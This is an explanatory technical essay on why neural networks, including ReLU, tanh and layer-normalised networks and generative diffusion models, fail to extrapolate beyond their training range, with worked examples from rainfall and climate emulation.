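# Why neural networks often fail to extrapolate beyond their training range, and whether generative models escape the problem

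## What it means to predict beyond the training range

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training tunes the weights on a set of examples until the function's outputs come close to the recorded answers. The examples always cover a limited set of conditions, such as the weather of certain decades. A well-trained network often predicts very well within those conditions but often does badly outside them. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) traces this finding to experiments from 1992 in which networks failed to continue simple polynomial curves.

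This weakness matters most when future conditions will differ from past ones. A network trained on past weather may have to forecast temperatures higher than any on record, and a network that fills in local rainfall for a climate model may have to do so for a planet several degrees warmer. In recent years many researchers have turned to generative models, which produce a range of plausible outcomes instead of one best guess. Some report better results in unfamiliar conditions, but researchers disagree about whether the models are really extrapolating or doing something easier that looks like extrapolation.

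### Inside the range, outside it, and merely different

The training range, which statisticians call the support, is the region of inputs that the training data cover. With one variable, this range is easy to identify. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained image generators to draw circles of a requested size, using the 16 whole-number radii from 5 to 20 pixels. A request for 12.5 pixels requires interpolation, because the value is new but lies between training values, while a request for 25 pixels requires extrapolation, because it lies outside the range.

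"Out-of-distribution" (OOD) is a weaker term than "extrapolation", though people often use the two interchangeably. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, use it for test inputs that come from a different distribution than the training inputs, while the relation between input and output stays the same. A test made up entirely of 6-pixel circles would be OOD in this sense, though every circle in it lies inside the training range. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) examined tests that hold back whole chemical or structural groups, and found that many of the test materials lay within the region covered by the training data. The models did well on these materials, even though the tests look like hard cases of extrapolation. A good score on an OOD test may therefore not be evidence of extrapolation.

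"Outside the training range" is hard to define when data has many variables. The usual definition uses the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the training points. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around a set of pins. Predicting at a new point inside the hull counts as interpolation, and predicting at one outside it counts as extrapolation. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) showed that this definition stops being useful for data such as images, where every pixel is a variable. The paper cites a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in *d* dimensions: as *d* grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds roughly 2^(*d*/2)/*d*. For 100 dimensions that is about eleven trillion examples, and a small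 photograph has thousands of dimensions. The appendix of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives the intuition that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional shape is close to its surface.

Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images, using the internal representation that a trained network computes for photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. They kept only some of the representation's 512 coordinates. With 10 coordinates, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images, but with 30, only 1% did. By this definition, every working image classifier extrapolates nearly all the time, so knowing that a network is extrapolating doesn't help predict how well it will perform.

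Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts that test images generally lie outside the convex hull of the training images in pixel space, but rejects the conclusion that classifying them must therefore be extrapolation. Points along a circular arc each lie outside the hull of the others, yet a point halfway between two neighbours is between them when measured along the arc. Images may be similar, since they have thousands of pixels but vary in far fewer ways. Bonnasse-Gahot took the last hidden layer of several small image classifiers, which holds 128 numbers, and found that 8 numbers, sometimes 4, could replace them with hardly any loss of accuracy. In that compressed space, the vast majority of test images lay inside the hull. Hull membership still predicted accuracy poorly, and closeness to individual training examples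 predicted it better.

These experiments cover only two simple image collections, so they don't establish what large networks do. They suggest that it is more useful to measure distance from the training data, in a space that reflects how the data vary, than to draw a sharp border around the data. Extrapolation is somewhat easier to describe in climate and weather problems than in photographs, because one can usually name the variable that has changed, such as the planet's average temperature or today's maximum relative to the previous record. Even so, a day with unprecedented heat can have ordinary winds.

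### What a network computes

The simplest design is the feedforward network, which passes the input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation, to every result. Without the activation, all the layers together would be equivalent to a single linear formula.

The most common activation, ReLU, returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU network's output is therefore made of flat pieces joined at creases, and training determines where the creases go. Older activations such as tanh saturate, meaning that their S-shaped curves level off at both ends. The choice of activation often makes little difference inside the training range, since both kinds of network can fit almost any smooth curve there, but it matters a great deal far from the data. Ziyin, Hartwig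 and Ueda (2020) proved in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* that, far enough out in any direction, a ReLU network's output follows a straight line and a tanh network's output approaches a constant.

### Why the best single answer is an average

A deterministic regressor is a model that returns one value for each input. Training usually minimises its squared error, the average of the squared gaps between its answers and the recorded outcomes. That choice fixes what the model aims at. Suppose the outcome *Y* varies among cases with the same input, and the model answers *a* for all of them. Then

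E[(*Y* − *a*)²] = Var(*Y*) + (E[*Y*] − *a*)².

The first term on the right is the spread of the outcomes, which does not depend on the answer *a*. The second is zero exactly when *a* equals E[*Y*], the average outcome among cases with that input, which statisticians call the conditional mean.

Suppose a weather situation brings no rain in four cases out of five and 50 mm in the fifth. Predicting 0 mm gives an average squared error of 0.2 × 50² = 500, and predicting 50 mm gives 0.8 × 50² = 2,000. The average is lowest, at 400, for a prediction of 10 mm. A network that has learned to minimise squared error perfectly, from unlimited data, will therefore predict a drizzle that never happens and miss every downpour. If it minimised absolute error instead, it would predict the median, which here is 0 mm.

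The same effect blurs images. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, describes a network that predicts the next frame in a video of a turning head. The head could be in many slightly different positions, and training on squared error makes the network predict their average, in which the ears practically vanish. In weather forecasting, the effect mutes extremes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that this muting follows directly from the target and the training loss, and that critics have been wrong to treat it as a defect of AI models. Their example is London's heat on 19 July 2022. In forecasts made 84 hours ahead, the mean of a physics-based ensemble (a set of forecasts for the same situation) was lower than the forecast from a single high-resolution physics run. A network trained on squared error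 estimates the same kind of mean.

### How generative models learn a distribution

For the rainy situation above, a good generative model would return 0 mm on about four draws in five and 50 mm on the rest. It takes random numbers as an extra input, so the same weather can lead to different outputs. Training is difficult because each recorded situation comes with only one outcome, not all the outcomes that were possible. There are three common solutions.

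A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into samples, and a discriminator, which receives both real and generated examples and outputs the probability that each one is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to separate the two groups and the generator to raise the discriminator's error. Goodfellow compares them to a counterfeiter and the police. If training reaches a balance between the two, the generated samples follow the same distribution as the data, and the discriminator can do no better than chance. A generator that always output 10 mm would fail at once because no real case looks like that.

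Diffusion models get there through noise. In the version that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, made practical, training takes a real example *x*₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

*x*ₜ = √ᾱₜ · *x*₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε,

where ᾱₜ shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number *t* rises to 1,000. A network receives the noisy mixture and the step number and estimates the noise. To make a new sample, the procedure starts from pure noise and runs backwards, at each step removing a little of the estimated noise and adding a smaller dose of fresh randomness. For tasks such as rainfall, the network also receives the large-scale weather as an input.

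The denoising network in a diffusion model is trained with squared error, so it is itself a regressor that predicts an average. The model can still produce samples that aren't averages because it generates them in many small steps. In the rain example, the first estimates, made from almost pure noise, are near 10 mm. Random changes then move the sample towards 0 mm or 50 mm, and later estimates settle on one of those values. But the denoising network is still an ordinary network fitted to a limited set of inputs, and it may fail outside that set like any other.

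The remaining approach scores the distribution directly. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of a forecast, when the outcome turns out to be *y*, is

CRPS = E|*Z* − *y*| − ½ E|*Z* − *Z*′|,

where *Z* and *Z*′ are two independent draws from the forecast and lower is better. The first term penalises draws that land far from the outcome. The second rewards spread, so bunching all the draws at one value brings no advantage unless the outcome really is certain. In the rain example, a forecast with the correct 80:20 split scores 8 on average, while a flat answer of 0 mm scores 10 and a flat answer of 10 mm scores 16. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, build a method on this idea: a network takes the input together with random noise, draws several outputs, and adjusts its weights to improve the score. For outputs with many values, such as a map, they use a generalisation called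 the energy score, which replaces the absolute difference with the distance between whole outputs.

All three methods are now used for weather and climate. None of their training losses covers inputs beyond the training range, so a generative model's behavior there is a by-product of what it learned within that range.

### Climate models, emulators and downscaling

A global climate model simulates the whole planet's atmosphere from physical equations, typically on a grid with cells around 150 km wide. These cells are far too large to show which valley floods. Downscaling turns this coarse output into fine local fields, such as daily rain. A regional climate model downscales by simulating the physics of a smaller area in detail, which takes a lot of computing time. An emulator is a learned model that imitates such a simulation quickly. Other emulators imitate a global climate model, or learn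 from a record of the real atmosphere and forecast the weather.

*Regional Climate Model Emulation with Diffusion Approaches* (Legasa, Doury and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical case. Its emulators take coarse maps of pressure, humidity, temperature and wind and return daily rain over most of France on a 12.5 km grid, with about 144 fine cells to each coarse one. The coarse maps don't contain enough information to determine the local rain. They come from the same regional simulation as the rain, so there is no mismatch between two models, yet the best deterministic emulators still reach an average spatial correlation of only about 0.83 with the simulated rain. Many rain maps are compatible with one coarse state, and a deterministic emulator has to return a single smoothed compromise between them. Legasa and colleagues add that losses designed for rainfall reduce this smoothing, so comparing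 a generative model with a plain squared-error network can exaggerate its advantage.

Their test also shows how data can be OOD without being outside the training range. They trained on simulations of the past and of a high-emissions future up to 2100, and tested on a future with moderate emissions. The test climate is different, but the training data include greater warming, so most test days probably lie within the training range.

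### Three behaviours that all look like flattening

When an emulator produces too little heavy rain in a warm climate, people often say it "flattens" the extremes. The shortfall can have at least three different causes.

Suppose the average rainfall from a certain kind of storm doubles with every 10 °C, from 5 mm at 0 °C to 10 mm at 10 °C and 20 mm at 20 °C. A network learns this from storms spread evenly between 0 and 20 °C. At 15 °C it correctly predicts the average, 14 mm, although some storms at that temperature bring 60 mm and others none. This smoothing happens inside the training range. It comes from predicting the conditional mean, and more data won't remove it.

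At 30 °C, the true average rainfall is 40 mm. A network might predict about 11 mm, the average over all its training storms. This is reversion to an average, and the predictions get worse as the inputs become less like the training data. Or the network might continue in a straight line with the slope it had at 20 °C, which gives about 34 mm. This is extension of the last fitted trend. The shortfall is small at first and grows with distance from the training range, because the true curve bends upwards. If the true curve bent downwards, extending the line would predict too much rain.

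A single figure for "missing extreme rain" doesn't distinguish between smoothing, reversion and extension. Only smoothing shows up in ordinary tests on held-back data from the training range. Telling reversion from extension requires moving the input step by step past the edge of that range and checking whether the output turns back or keeps climbing.

The distinction matters because generative training directly addresses smoothing but has no obvious bearing on the other problems. A generative model could sample varied storms for a 30 °C climate, some of them violent, from the distribution for 20 °C. It would predict extreme rain in the warmer climate better than a deterministic regressor, even though it had not extrapolated.

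Researchers disagree about how networks behave beyond their training range and whether generative training changes this. Kang and colleagues argue that on unfamiliar inputs, a network's output tends to move towards the constant answer that would have done best in training if the network had ignored its input. According to Xu and colleagues, ReLU networks continue in nearly straight lines almost immediately outside the data, so they miss most curves unless a suitable nonlinearity is built into the network's design or its inputs. Shen and Meinshausen are more hopeful, arguing that under certain assumptions about where the randomness enters, learning the whole distribution inside the range gives information about the function outside it. Sethi and colleagues, however, find that diffusion models extrapolate only slightly, producing correct circles up to 24 pixels but incorrect ones from 27. Aguilar,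 Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* that the type of model matters less than the assumptions built into it, because infinitely many functions agree inside any training range and differ beyond it.

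## The view that networks fall back to an average answer

Kang and colleagues propose that as high-dimensional inputs become more out-of-distribution (OOD), a neural network's predictions tend towards a constant. This constant is often close to the optimal constant solution (OCS), the single answer that minimises average training loss if the network ignores its input. The pattern they found is more orderly than the erratic behaviour and confident wrong answers that many researchers expect on unfamiliar inputs. An emulator that followed this pattern would give increasingly similar answers as the climate moved away from its training data.

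### The best answer without looking at the input

For training outcomes *y*₁, …, *y*_N and a loss function ℓ, the OCS is the value of *f* that minimises

(1/*N*) Σᵢ ℓ(*f*, *yᵢ*).

The formula for the OCS doesn't include the input, so unlike the conditional mean, the OCS is computed over all the training cases together. Its value depends on the loss function.

With squared error, the OCS is the mean of the training outcomes. In the earlier storm example, this mean is 11 mm, which is what a reverting network would predict at 30 °C.

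Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If class *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of the training data and the network always answers with the same probabilities *qᵢ*, its average loss is −Σ *pᵢ* log *qᵢ*. This is lowest when every *qᵢ* equals *pᵢ*, so the OCS is the set of class frequencies. With ten equally common classes, the OCS gives each a probability of 10%.

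A network can also output the mean μ and standard deviation *s* of a bell curve. The Gaussian likelihood loss is then log *s*² + (*y* − μ)²/*s*². If the outputs must be the same for every input, the loss is lowest when μ and *s*² are the mean and variance of all the training outcomes. That variance is usually much larger than the variance of outcomes for any one input, so a network that reverts to the OCS outputs a larger *s*, which indicates more uncertainty.

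In the Gaussian case, the predicted variance went up when Kang and colleagues rotated handwritten digits or added noise to small photographs. This helped them rule out the simpler explanation that a network's outputs get smaller on unfamiliar inputs.

They did not test generative models, but the formula extends to them. Under the CRPS, the best forecast that ignores the input is the distribution of all the training outcomes. A generative model that reverted to that distribution would produce a realistic variety of storms, all typical of the training climate.

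### Tests on eight datasets

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on data that differed from the training data. For images, they used convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture. For text, they used DistilBERT, a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Some of the differences were artificial, such as blur added to faces. Others were natural. Networks trained on photographs were tested on sketches of the same objects, and a network trained on skin images was tested on images from patients in other countries.

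To measure how far each test set had shifted from the training data, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell test examples from training examples. The OOD score is the average probability the classifier gives that the test examples came from the test set. A score of 0.5 means it cannot tell the two sets apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. They measured the distance between predictions and the OCS by the squared difference for squared-error networks. For the others they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Predictions moved closer to the OCS as the OOD score rose, and the trend was fairly consistent across losses, network designs and types of input.

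This evidence is broad, but applying it to climate emulators requires some care. The OOD score measures how easily two datasets can be told apart, not how far the data lie outside the training range. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a subset of the training data with one unusual feature could get a high score even though the network performs well on it. For a set of Amazon reviews, they strengthened the shift by keeping only the reviews that the network had misclassified. Classifiers tend to make less confident predictions when they are wrong, so this choice probably pushed those predictions towards the OCS.

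Another problem with these tests is that blur and noise destroy information. Even an ideal predictor would stay near the average when guessing the age of a badly blurred face, so some of the reversion may be the right response to a poor input. But a record temperature from a working thermometer is as informative as any other reading, and the right response to it may be far from average.

### How the signal fades

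The proposed mechanism works layer by layer. Each layer receives a list of numbers φ, called features, and computes σ(*W*φ + *b*), where *W* is the weights, *b* the biases and σ the activation function. Training inputs produce features that vary in only a few directions, and training lines up the weights with those directions.

In an extreme case, a layer's weights are (2, 0), so it responds only to the first of two features. A training input with features (3, 1) gives 2 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 6. An unfamiliar input with features (1, 3), a vector of the same length, gives only 2. If three layers in a row each pass on a third of the usual signal, one twenty-seventh of it is left. The biases do not depend on the input, so they keep their full size and come to dominate the output.

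Kang and colleagues checked each step on networks for handwritten digits and small photographs. As they increased the rotation or noise, *W*φ became smaller in the later layers than for training inputs, and the gap widened with depth. A smaller share of each feature vector lay along the main directions of the weights. The output they calculated for a zero signal at a late layer, with only the biases contributing, closely matched the OCS. The signal also shrank in a larger network trained on ImageNet, and in networks with and without normalisation layers.

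The paper's theory partly explains why the biases should add up to the OCS, for a two-class network with a single bias at the end. Each training example is labelled −1 or +1, and training makes the bias proportional to the sum of the labels of the examples that the network classifies least decisively. If the two classes occur in the same proportions among those examples as in the whole training set, the bias approximates the OCS.

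The main theorem concerns ReLU networks of the form *W*_L σ(*W*_(L−1) … σ(*W*₁*x*)), which have no biases at all. It assumes two classes, an exponential loss and gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Such training drives deep, wide networks towards the smallest weights that separate the training data by a fixed margin. In that solution each weight matrix has a rank close to one, meaning that it responds to almost nothing outside a single direction. If the unfamiliar features at any layer have an average overlap of at most ε with that layer's direction, the average size of the output is at most about

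*C*₀(ε + *C*₂^(−1/*L*) √((*L* + 1)/*L*)),

where *L* is the number of layers and *C*₀ and *C*₂ are constants. The second term in the brackets remains even when ε is zero, although an earlier line of the proof contains a tighter expression that vanishes as the network gets deeper.

Kang and colleagues hypothesize that unfamiliar inputs miss the narrow direction, and their measurements support this, but the theorem does not prove it. The theorem also covers only inputs of length 1 or less, which matters because doubling the input to a ReLU network without biases doubles the output. The signal from an input in an unfamiliar direction may fade, but an input that goes further in a familiar direction produces a stronger signal. Extreme heat may be closer to the second case, since it is more of something the network has already seen.

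### Exceptions and later tests

Both exceptions in the paper fit this distinction between direction and strength. One is adversarial inputs, which an attacker makes by changing every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the network's error. The altered digits had a higher OOD score than ordinary ones, yet their features were larger and the predictions moved away from the OCS. The other is a network that estimates age from faces. Blur made it revert to the OCS, but impulse noise, which scatters stray pixels over the image, made it predict higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

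Research on detecting unfamiliar images gives mixed support for the fading mechanism. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) describes a classifier that reduces each small photograph to two features, which can be plotted as a point on a plane. Images of house numbers, from a different collection, clustered near the origin, as the mechanism predicts. But *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that natural out-of-distribution images tend to have larger features than ImageNet images. This finding shows that small features are not a general mark of unfamiliar inputs. It does not refute reversion, because large features can still give a weak output if they point away from the final weights.

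Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, studied networks that receive a table of labelled examples with each new case and need no further training. They argue informally that such a network is less certain of its answers on shifted cases, as it would be if it reverted to the class frequencies, and they use this idea to build an alarm for harmful shifts. They prove that the alarm's signal separates shifted cases from familiar ones, but only for extreme shifts and under a condition that failed on all ten benchmarks where they estimated it. Proofs of this kind may not apply to milder shifts, such as a climate that is a few degrees warmer.

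Language models offer a more controlled test, because researchers can change the fallback answer and see whether the predictions follow. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) finetuned the language model Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the original model did badly on it. When the correct answers in the training data were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, the model's predictions on unfamiliar test questions approached an even spread. When the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were half B and half C, while the familiar ones still used all four letters, the predictions on unfamiliar test questions approached that split instead.

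The model was therefore falling back on the best constant answer for the unfamiliar part of its training data. This refines the original hypothesis, in which the average covers all the training data. Kang, Wallace and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier training on general text, which gives a language model familiar knowledge that an ordinary network lacks.

### Making the fallback a cautious one

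Since the OCS depends on the loss, a designer can choose a loss whose OCS is a safe action. Kang and colleagues demonstrate this with a classifier that can abstain. The reward is +1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Their network is trained with squared error to predict the reward of each option, and it picks the option with the highest prediction.

Suppose there are ten equally common classes. If the network ignores the image, any given class is correct one time in ten, so its average reward is

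0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5.

A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −4, and abstaining scores 0, so a network that has reverted to the optimal constant solution (OCS) abstains. On familiar images, it should name a class whenever its probability *p* of being right is above 80%, because the expected score, *p* − 4(1 − *p*), is then positive.

In tests on four datasets, the network abstained more often as the shift grew. It earned clearly more reward on shifted images than a standard classifier, which almost never abstained because abstaining was never the correct label in its training. The comparison slightly favors the network, since a standard classifier could also be given a rule to abstain whenever its top probability is below 80%. The experiment's upper benchmark uses a similar rule, but it adjusts the probabilities using the shifted data, which would not be available in practice.

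The caution comes entirely from the rewards. If the reward for a wrong answer were −0.1 instead of −4, choosing any class would earn +0.01 on average, and the same reversion would produce a blind guess. This switch occurred in the language-model experiments. With four options, +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, a random guess earns −1.75 on average. The model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions when the reward for abstaining was also −3, and increasingly abstained when it was 0.

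### Models that flatten by construction

Some models level off outside the training range whatever the data look like, and the level need not be the OCS. Decision trees are the clearest example. A tree uses a series of thresholds to divide the inputs into regions and predicts one fixed value for each region, usually the average outcome of the training cases in it. Suppose the last region in the storm example begins at 18 °C and the tree predicts about 19 mm there. It predicts the same value at 30 °C, because there is no higher threshold. That value reflects the training cases at the edge of the range, whereas the OCS would be 11 mm. Tree ensembles such as XGBoost, a widely used system, add up the predictions of many trees, so their output is also constant beyond the outermost threshold.

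Saturating activations also flatten a network's output, but at a height that is hard to predict. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained a small network with sigmoid activations, which are S-shaped like tanh, to reproduce *x*² for *x* between −3 and 3. Outside that range, its output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Both levels are well above 9, the largest value in training, and further still above the OCS, which is 3, the average of *x*² over the range. The height of such a plateau depends on which hidden units are still active far from the data, where there are no training examples to constrain it.

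Layer normalisation, a standard network component, can also limit how large the output gets. It subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22). However large the original values are, the later layers never receive an extreme input.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved a version of this intuition for infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained until they converge. Without layer normalisation, the expected prediction, averaged over random starting weights, grows without limit for some training sets. With one such layer anywhere in the network, the expected prediction stays bounded at any distance from the data. This result depends on the training process, because the paper also shows that some weights minimise the training loss but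 still allow arbitrarily large outputs, even with layer normalisation.

In experiments, ordinary-sized networks trained on points from a sine curve, a straight line and a quadratic continued the local trend at the edge of the data when they had no layer normalisation. With layer normalisation, their outputs soon levelled off, which is wrong for the straight line.

In a test on proteins, the ceiling was associated with better predictions. The models had to predict a measure of structural difference after training only on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms. The table gives each model's *R*², the share of variation it explains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean.

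| Model | Proteins within the training range | Larger proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Network with layer normalisation | 0.59–0.60 | 0.50 |
| Network without it | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.27 |

Networks without layer normalisation made more extreme predictions for large proteins, and Ziomek and colleagues attribute the improvement from layer normalisation to avoiding those predictions. The XGBoost result complicates this explanation, because a tree ensemble's predictions are also bounded, yet it did no better than the unbounded network. Where a model's predictions level off, and how they behave before that point, must therefore matter as much as whether they have a limit.

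Layer normalisation cannot be the whole cause of reversion to the OCS, since Kang and colleagues saw features fade without it. To reconcile the two sets of results, Ziomek and colleagues suggest that a ReLU network with very many input dimensions may be nearly constant across much of the region outside the data and start to grow only further out.

### When a bounded answer helps

A ceiling on a network's output is useful when an extreme output would do damage. Ziomek and colleagues give the example of a robot arm whose controller sets voltages from camera images. If the scene is brighter than anything in training, a bounded network cannot set an enormous voltage. They add that a stable prediction is not always correct.

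A ceiling on a transformer's output can make its answers wrong. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) gave small transformers several points from a line or a polynomial and asked for the value at another *x*. The training coefficients lay between −1 and 1. For lines in that range, the mean squared error was about 0.00001. When the coefficients came from a range ten times as wide, the error rose to 27, although ordinary least squares finds the exact answer from the same points.

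The transformers' predictions stopped at fixed limits, which an earlier paper, *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (2024), had called boundary values. That paper reported limits of about ±13.7 for one model and ±12 for another, and suggested that they reflect the largest and smallest values in training. Because the predictions stopped at extreme values, the models were not returning to the average.

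Naim and colleagues traced the hard limit to the normalisation layer just before the output. Normalisation deeper inside a transformer does not create a hard limit by itself, because shortcut connections carry unnormalised values around it. A new model trained without the final normalisation layer had no hard limit, but its error at the widest range was 36, so the limit had not been masking a correct rule.

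Rocha and colleagues argue that falling back to a constant is in some respects more dangerous than producing an absurd value, because a plausible, middling answer arouses less suspicion. The abstaining classifier avoids this problem because anyone can see when it abstains. But a rainfall network trained on squared error would return 11 mm with no sign that it had stopped responding to its input.

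For rainfall in a warmer world, reverting to the average answer would be a fault even in a network that reports its uncertainty. In the storm example, the training outcomes have a mean of 10.8 mm and a standard deviation of 4.3 mm, ignoring variation between storms at the same temperature. If a network with a Gaussian loss reverted to these values, the true 40 mm at 30 °C would be almost seven standard deviations above its prediction, and the network would give it almost no probability. Including variation between storms would widen the spread, but only by as much as the training climate contained.

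## The view that networks extend their last trend and the data cannot correct them

A ReLU network trained on a simple curve usually continues in a straight line outside its training range, rather than falling back to an average. Some researchers see this as the typical way networks fail, and many of them make the broader claim that data from inside the range cannot correct the error, because many different continuations fit the data equally well.

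### Why the last piece never ends

With a single input *x*, a hidden ReLU unit computes max(0, *wx* + *b*), which is zero on one side of the point *x* = −*b*/*w* and a sloping line on the other. Each unit therefore adds one bend to the network's output, so a network with one layer of twelve hidden units has at most twelve bends. Deeper networks can have far more, but the number is always finite, and the output is a straight line beyond the outermost bend.

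Take *f*(*x*) = *x*², with training data between −3 and 3. Suppose the last piece of the fitted network joins the points at *x* = 2.5 and *x* = 3, where the true values are 6.25 and 9. Its slope is (9 − 6.25)/0.5 = 5.5. At *x* = 6 the network predicts 9 + 3 × 5.5 = 25.5, while the true value is 36. At a distance *u* beyond the edge, the shortfall is

(3 + *u*)² − (9 + 5.5*u*) = 0.5*u* + *u*².

The 0.5*u* term arises because the last piece is slightly too flat. More units and more data could shorten that piece and bring its slope closer to 6, the true slope at the edge. The *u*² term would remain, so even a perfect fit inside the range would give only 27 at *x* = 6.

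Rocha and colleagues trained a network of this kind, with twelve hidden units, to fit *x*² between −3 and 3. When they raised the number of training points from 5 to 150, the error inside the range fell by a factor of about eight, but the number of creases in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mainly moved the creases to better positions, and nothing in the data favored placing one outside the range.

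A straight continuation is sometimes correct. The function |*x*| is two straight lines that meet at zero, and a ReLU network trained on both sides of the corner extrapolates it almost perfectly. But the training range must contain every corner. Rocha and colleagues give the example of a sawtooth with fifty teeth. A ReLU network could represent it exactly, but training on three teeth gives it no information about the other forty-seven.

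Smoother activations don't necessarily avoid the problem. GELU, which is common in transformers, returns almost exactly its input when that is large and positive, and almost zero when it is large and negative. A GELU network can still grow on both sides of the data, because units with positive input weights grow on one side and units with negative weights grow on the other. Rocha and colleagues found this in a network of 64 GELU units trained on *x*², of which 34 had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones. At *x* = 200 the network predicted about 1,100 instead of 40,000. Between −6 and 6, though, it followed *x*² more closely than a ReLU or a sigmoid network did, so a test limited to that range would have overstated how well it extrapolates.

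Other network designs extrapolate in other shapes. The survey *Hadamard product in deep learning* (2025) describes polynomial networks, which multiply features together. Far from the data, their output along any direction follows a polynomial whose maximum degree depends on the design. Such a network can continue *x*², but a polynomial of the right degree can still be the wrong curve.

### How soon the line begins

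A ReLU network's output has a finite number of creases, so it must eventually follow a straight line. The last crease could be far from the data, but in practice it rarely is. Xu and colleagues trained ReLU networks on several nonlinear functions and fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training range. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variation.

Their theorem explains this for an idealised two-layer ReLU network trained to minimise squared error in the neural tangent kernel regime. In this regime, the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights of a suitable size, and learns by gradient descent in infinitely small steps. Training is then equivalent to kernel regression, which predicts from the similarity between a new input and each training input. The neural tangent kernel is the formula for that similarity.

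Choose any direction **v** from the origin, the point where all inputs are zero, and go out to the point *t***v**. Then go a further distance *h* and compare the two outputs. The theorem states that as *t* grows,

[*f*(*t***v** + *h***v**) − *f*(*t***v**)] / *h* → β,

where β is a constant that depends on the direction and the training data. The gap between the two sides shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, so going ten times further out makes the output about ten times closer to straight. The proof covers only two-layer networks, but Xu and colleagues saw the same behaviour in networks of various depths and widths.

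The theorem does not require β to match the true slope at the edge of the data, although networks without layer normalisation continued the local trend in the one-input toy experiments of Ziomek and colleagues. With several inputs, a network can extrapolate wrongly even when the target is linear. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealised network learns a linear function everywhere, given enough data, if the training data cover every direction from the origin. When they held one input fixed during training, or restricted some inputs to negative values, the errors outside the range became much larger. A network may therefore fail to extrapolate because it learns the wrong slope, as well as because it does not follow a curve in the target.

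Kim (2025) found an exception in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*. Kim moved all the training data infinitely far from the origin in one direction and tested the network near the origin, instead of moving the test point away from the data. The same idealised network then extrapolates quadratically. This is possible because the kernel's measure of similarity between points changes when the training and test points are shifted together, although it stays the same when they are rotated together about the origin.

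The result doesn't conflict with the linear theorem, which concerns test points far from the origin. It also doesn't guarantee that the quadratic is the right one, and in some directions the second derivative is zero. Practitioners commonly shift inputs so that the training data surround the origin, so Kim's setup is probably rare.

### Many functions fit the same data

So far the trouble could lie with ReLU and similar activations. But Aguilar and colleagues argue that no choice of network can solve the problem using the training data alone. They compared sin *x* with the polynomial

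*x* − *x*³/6 + *x*⁵/120 − *x*⁷/5,040 + *x*⁹/362,880,

which is the beginning of the infinite series for the sine, known as its Taylor series. Between −π and π the two curves differ by less than 1.1%. At 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 12, and by 3π the polynomial has reached almost 800.

Aguilar and colleagues trained an ordinary network with tanh activations on each function in turn, using only values between −π and π. They also tested TimesFM, a forecasting model already trained on other time series, by giving it the same stretch of each curve to continue. The table shows the errors between π and 3π as a percentage of the average size of the true function. A model that always output zero would have an error of 100%.

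| Model | Source of the data | Error measured against the sine | Error measured against the polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh network | Sine | 155.9% | 100.6% |
| Tanh network | Polynomial | 154.3% | 100.5% |
| TimesFM | Sine | 8.9% | 99.8% |
| TimesFM | Polynomial | 9.5% | 99.8% |

Each model's scores are almost the same whichever function generated the data. The tanh network fitted both functions to within 1% inside the window, then levelled off outside it. TimesFM continued both with something close to a sine wave, which was a good prediction for one function and a very poor one for the other. When Aguilar and colleagues gave the tanh network sin *x* and cos *x* as inputs instead of *x*, its error on the sine fell to 0.3%.

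This experiment had no noise, so the data did contain enough information to tell the two functions apart. SINDy, a method that searches for a short equation, recovered the polynomial exactly when given data from it, but when given data from the sine, its continuation was wrong by more than 9,999%.

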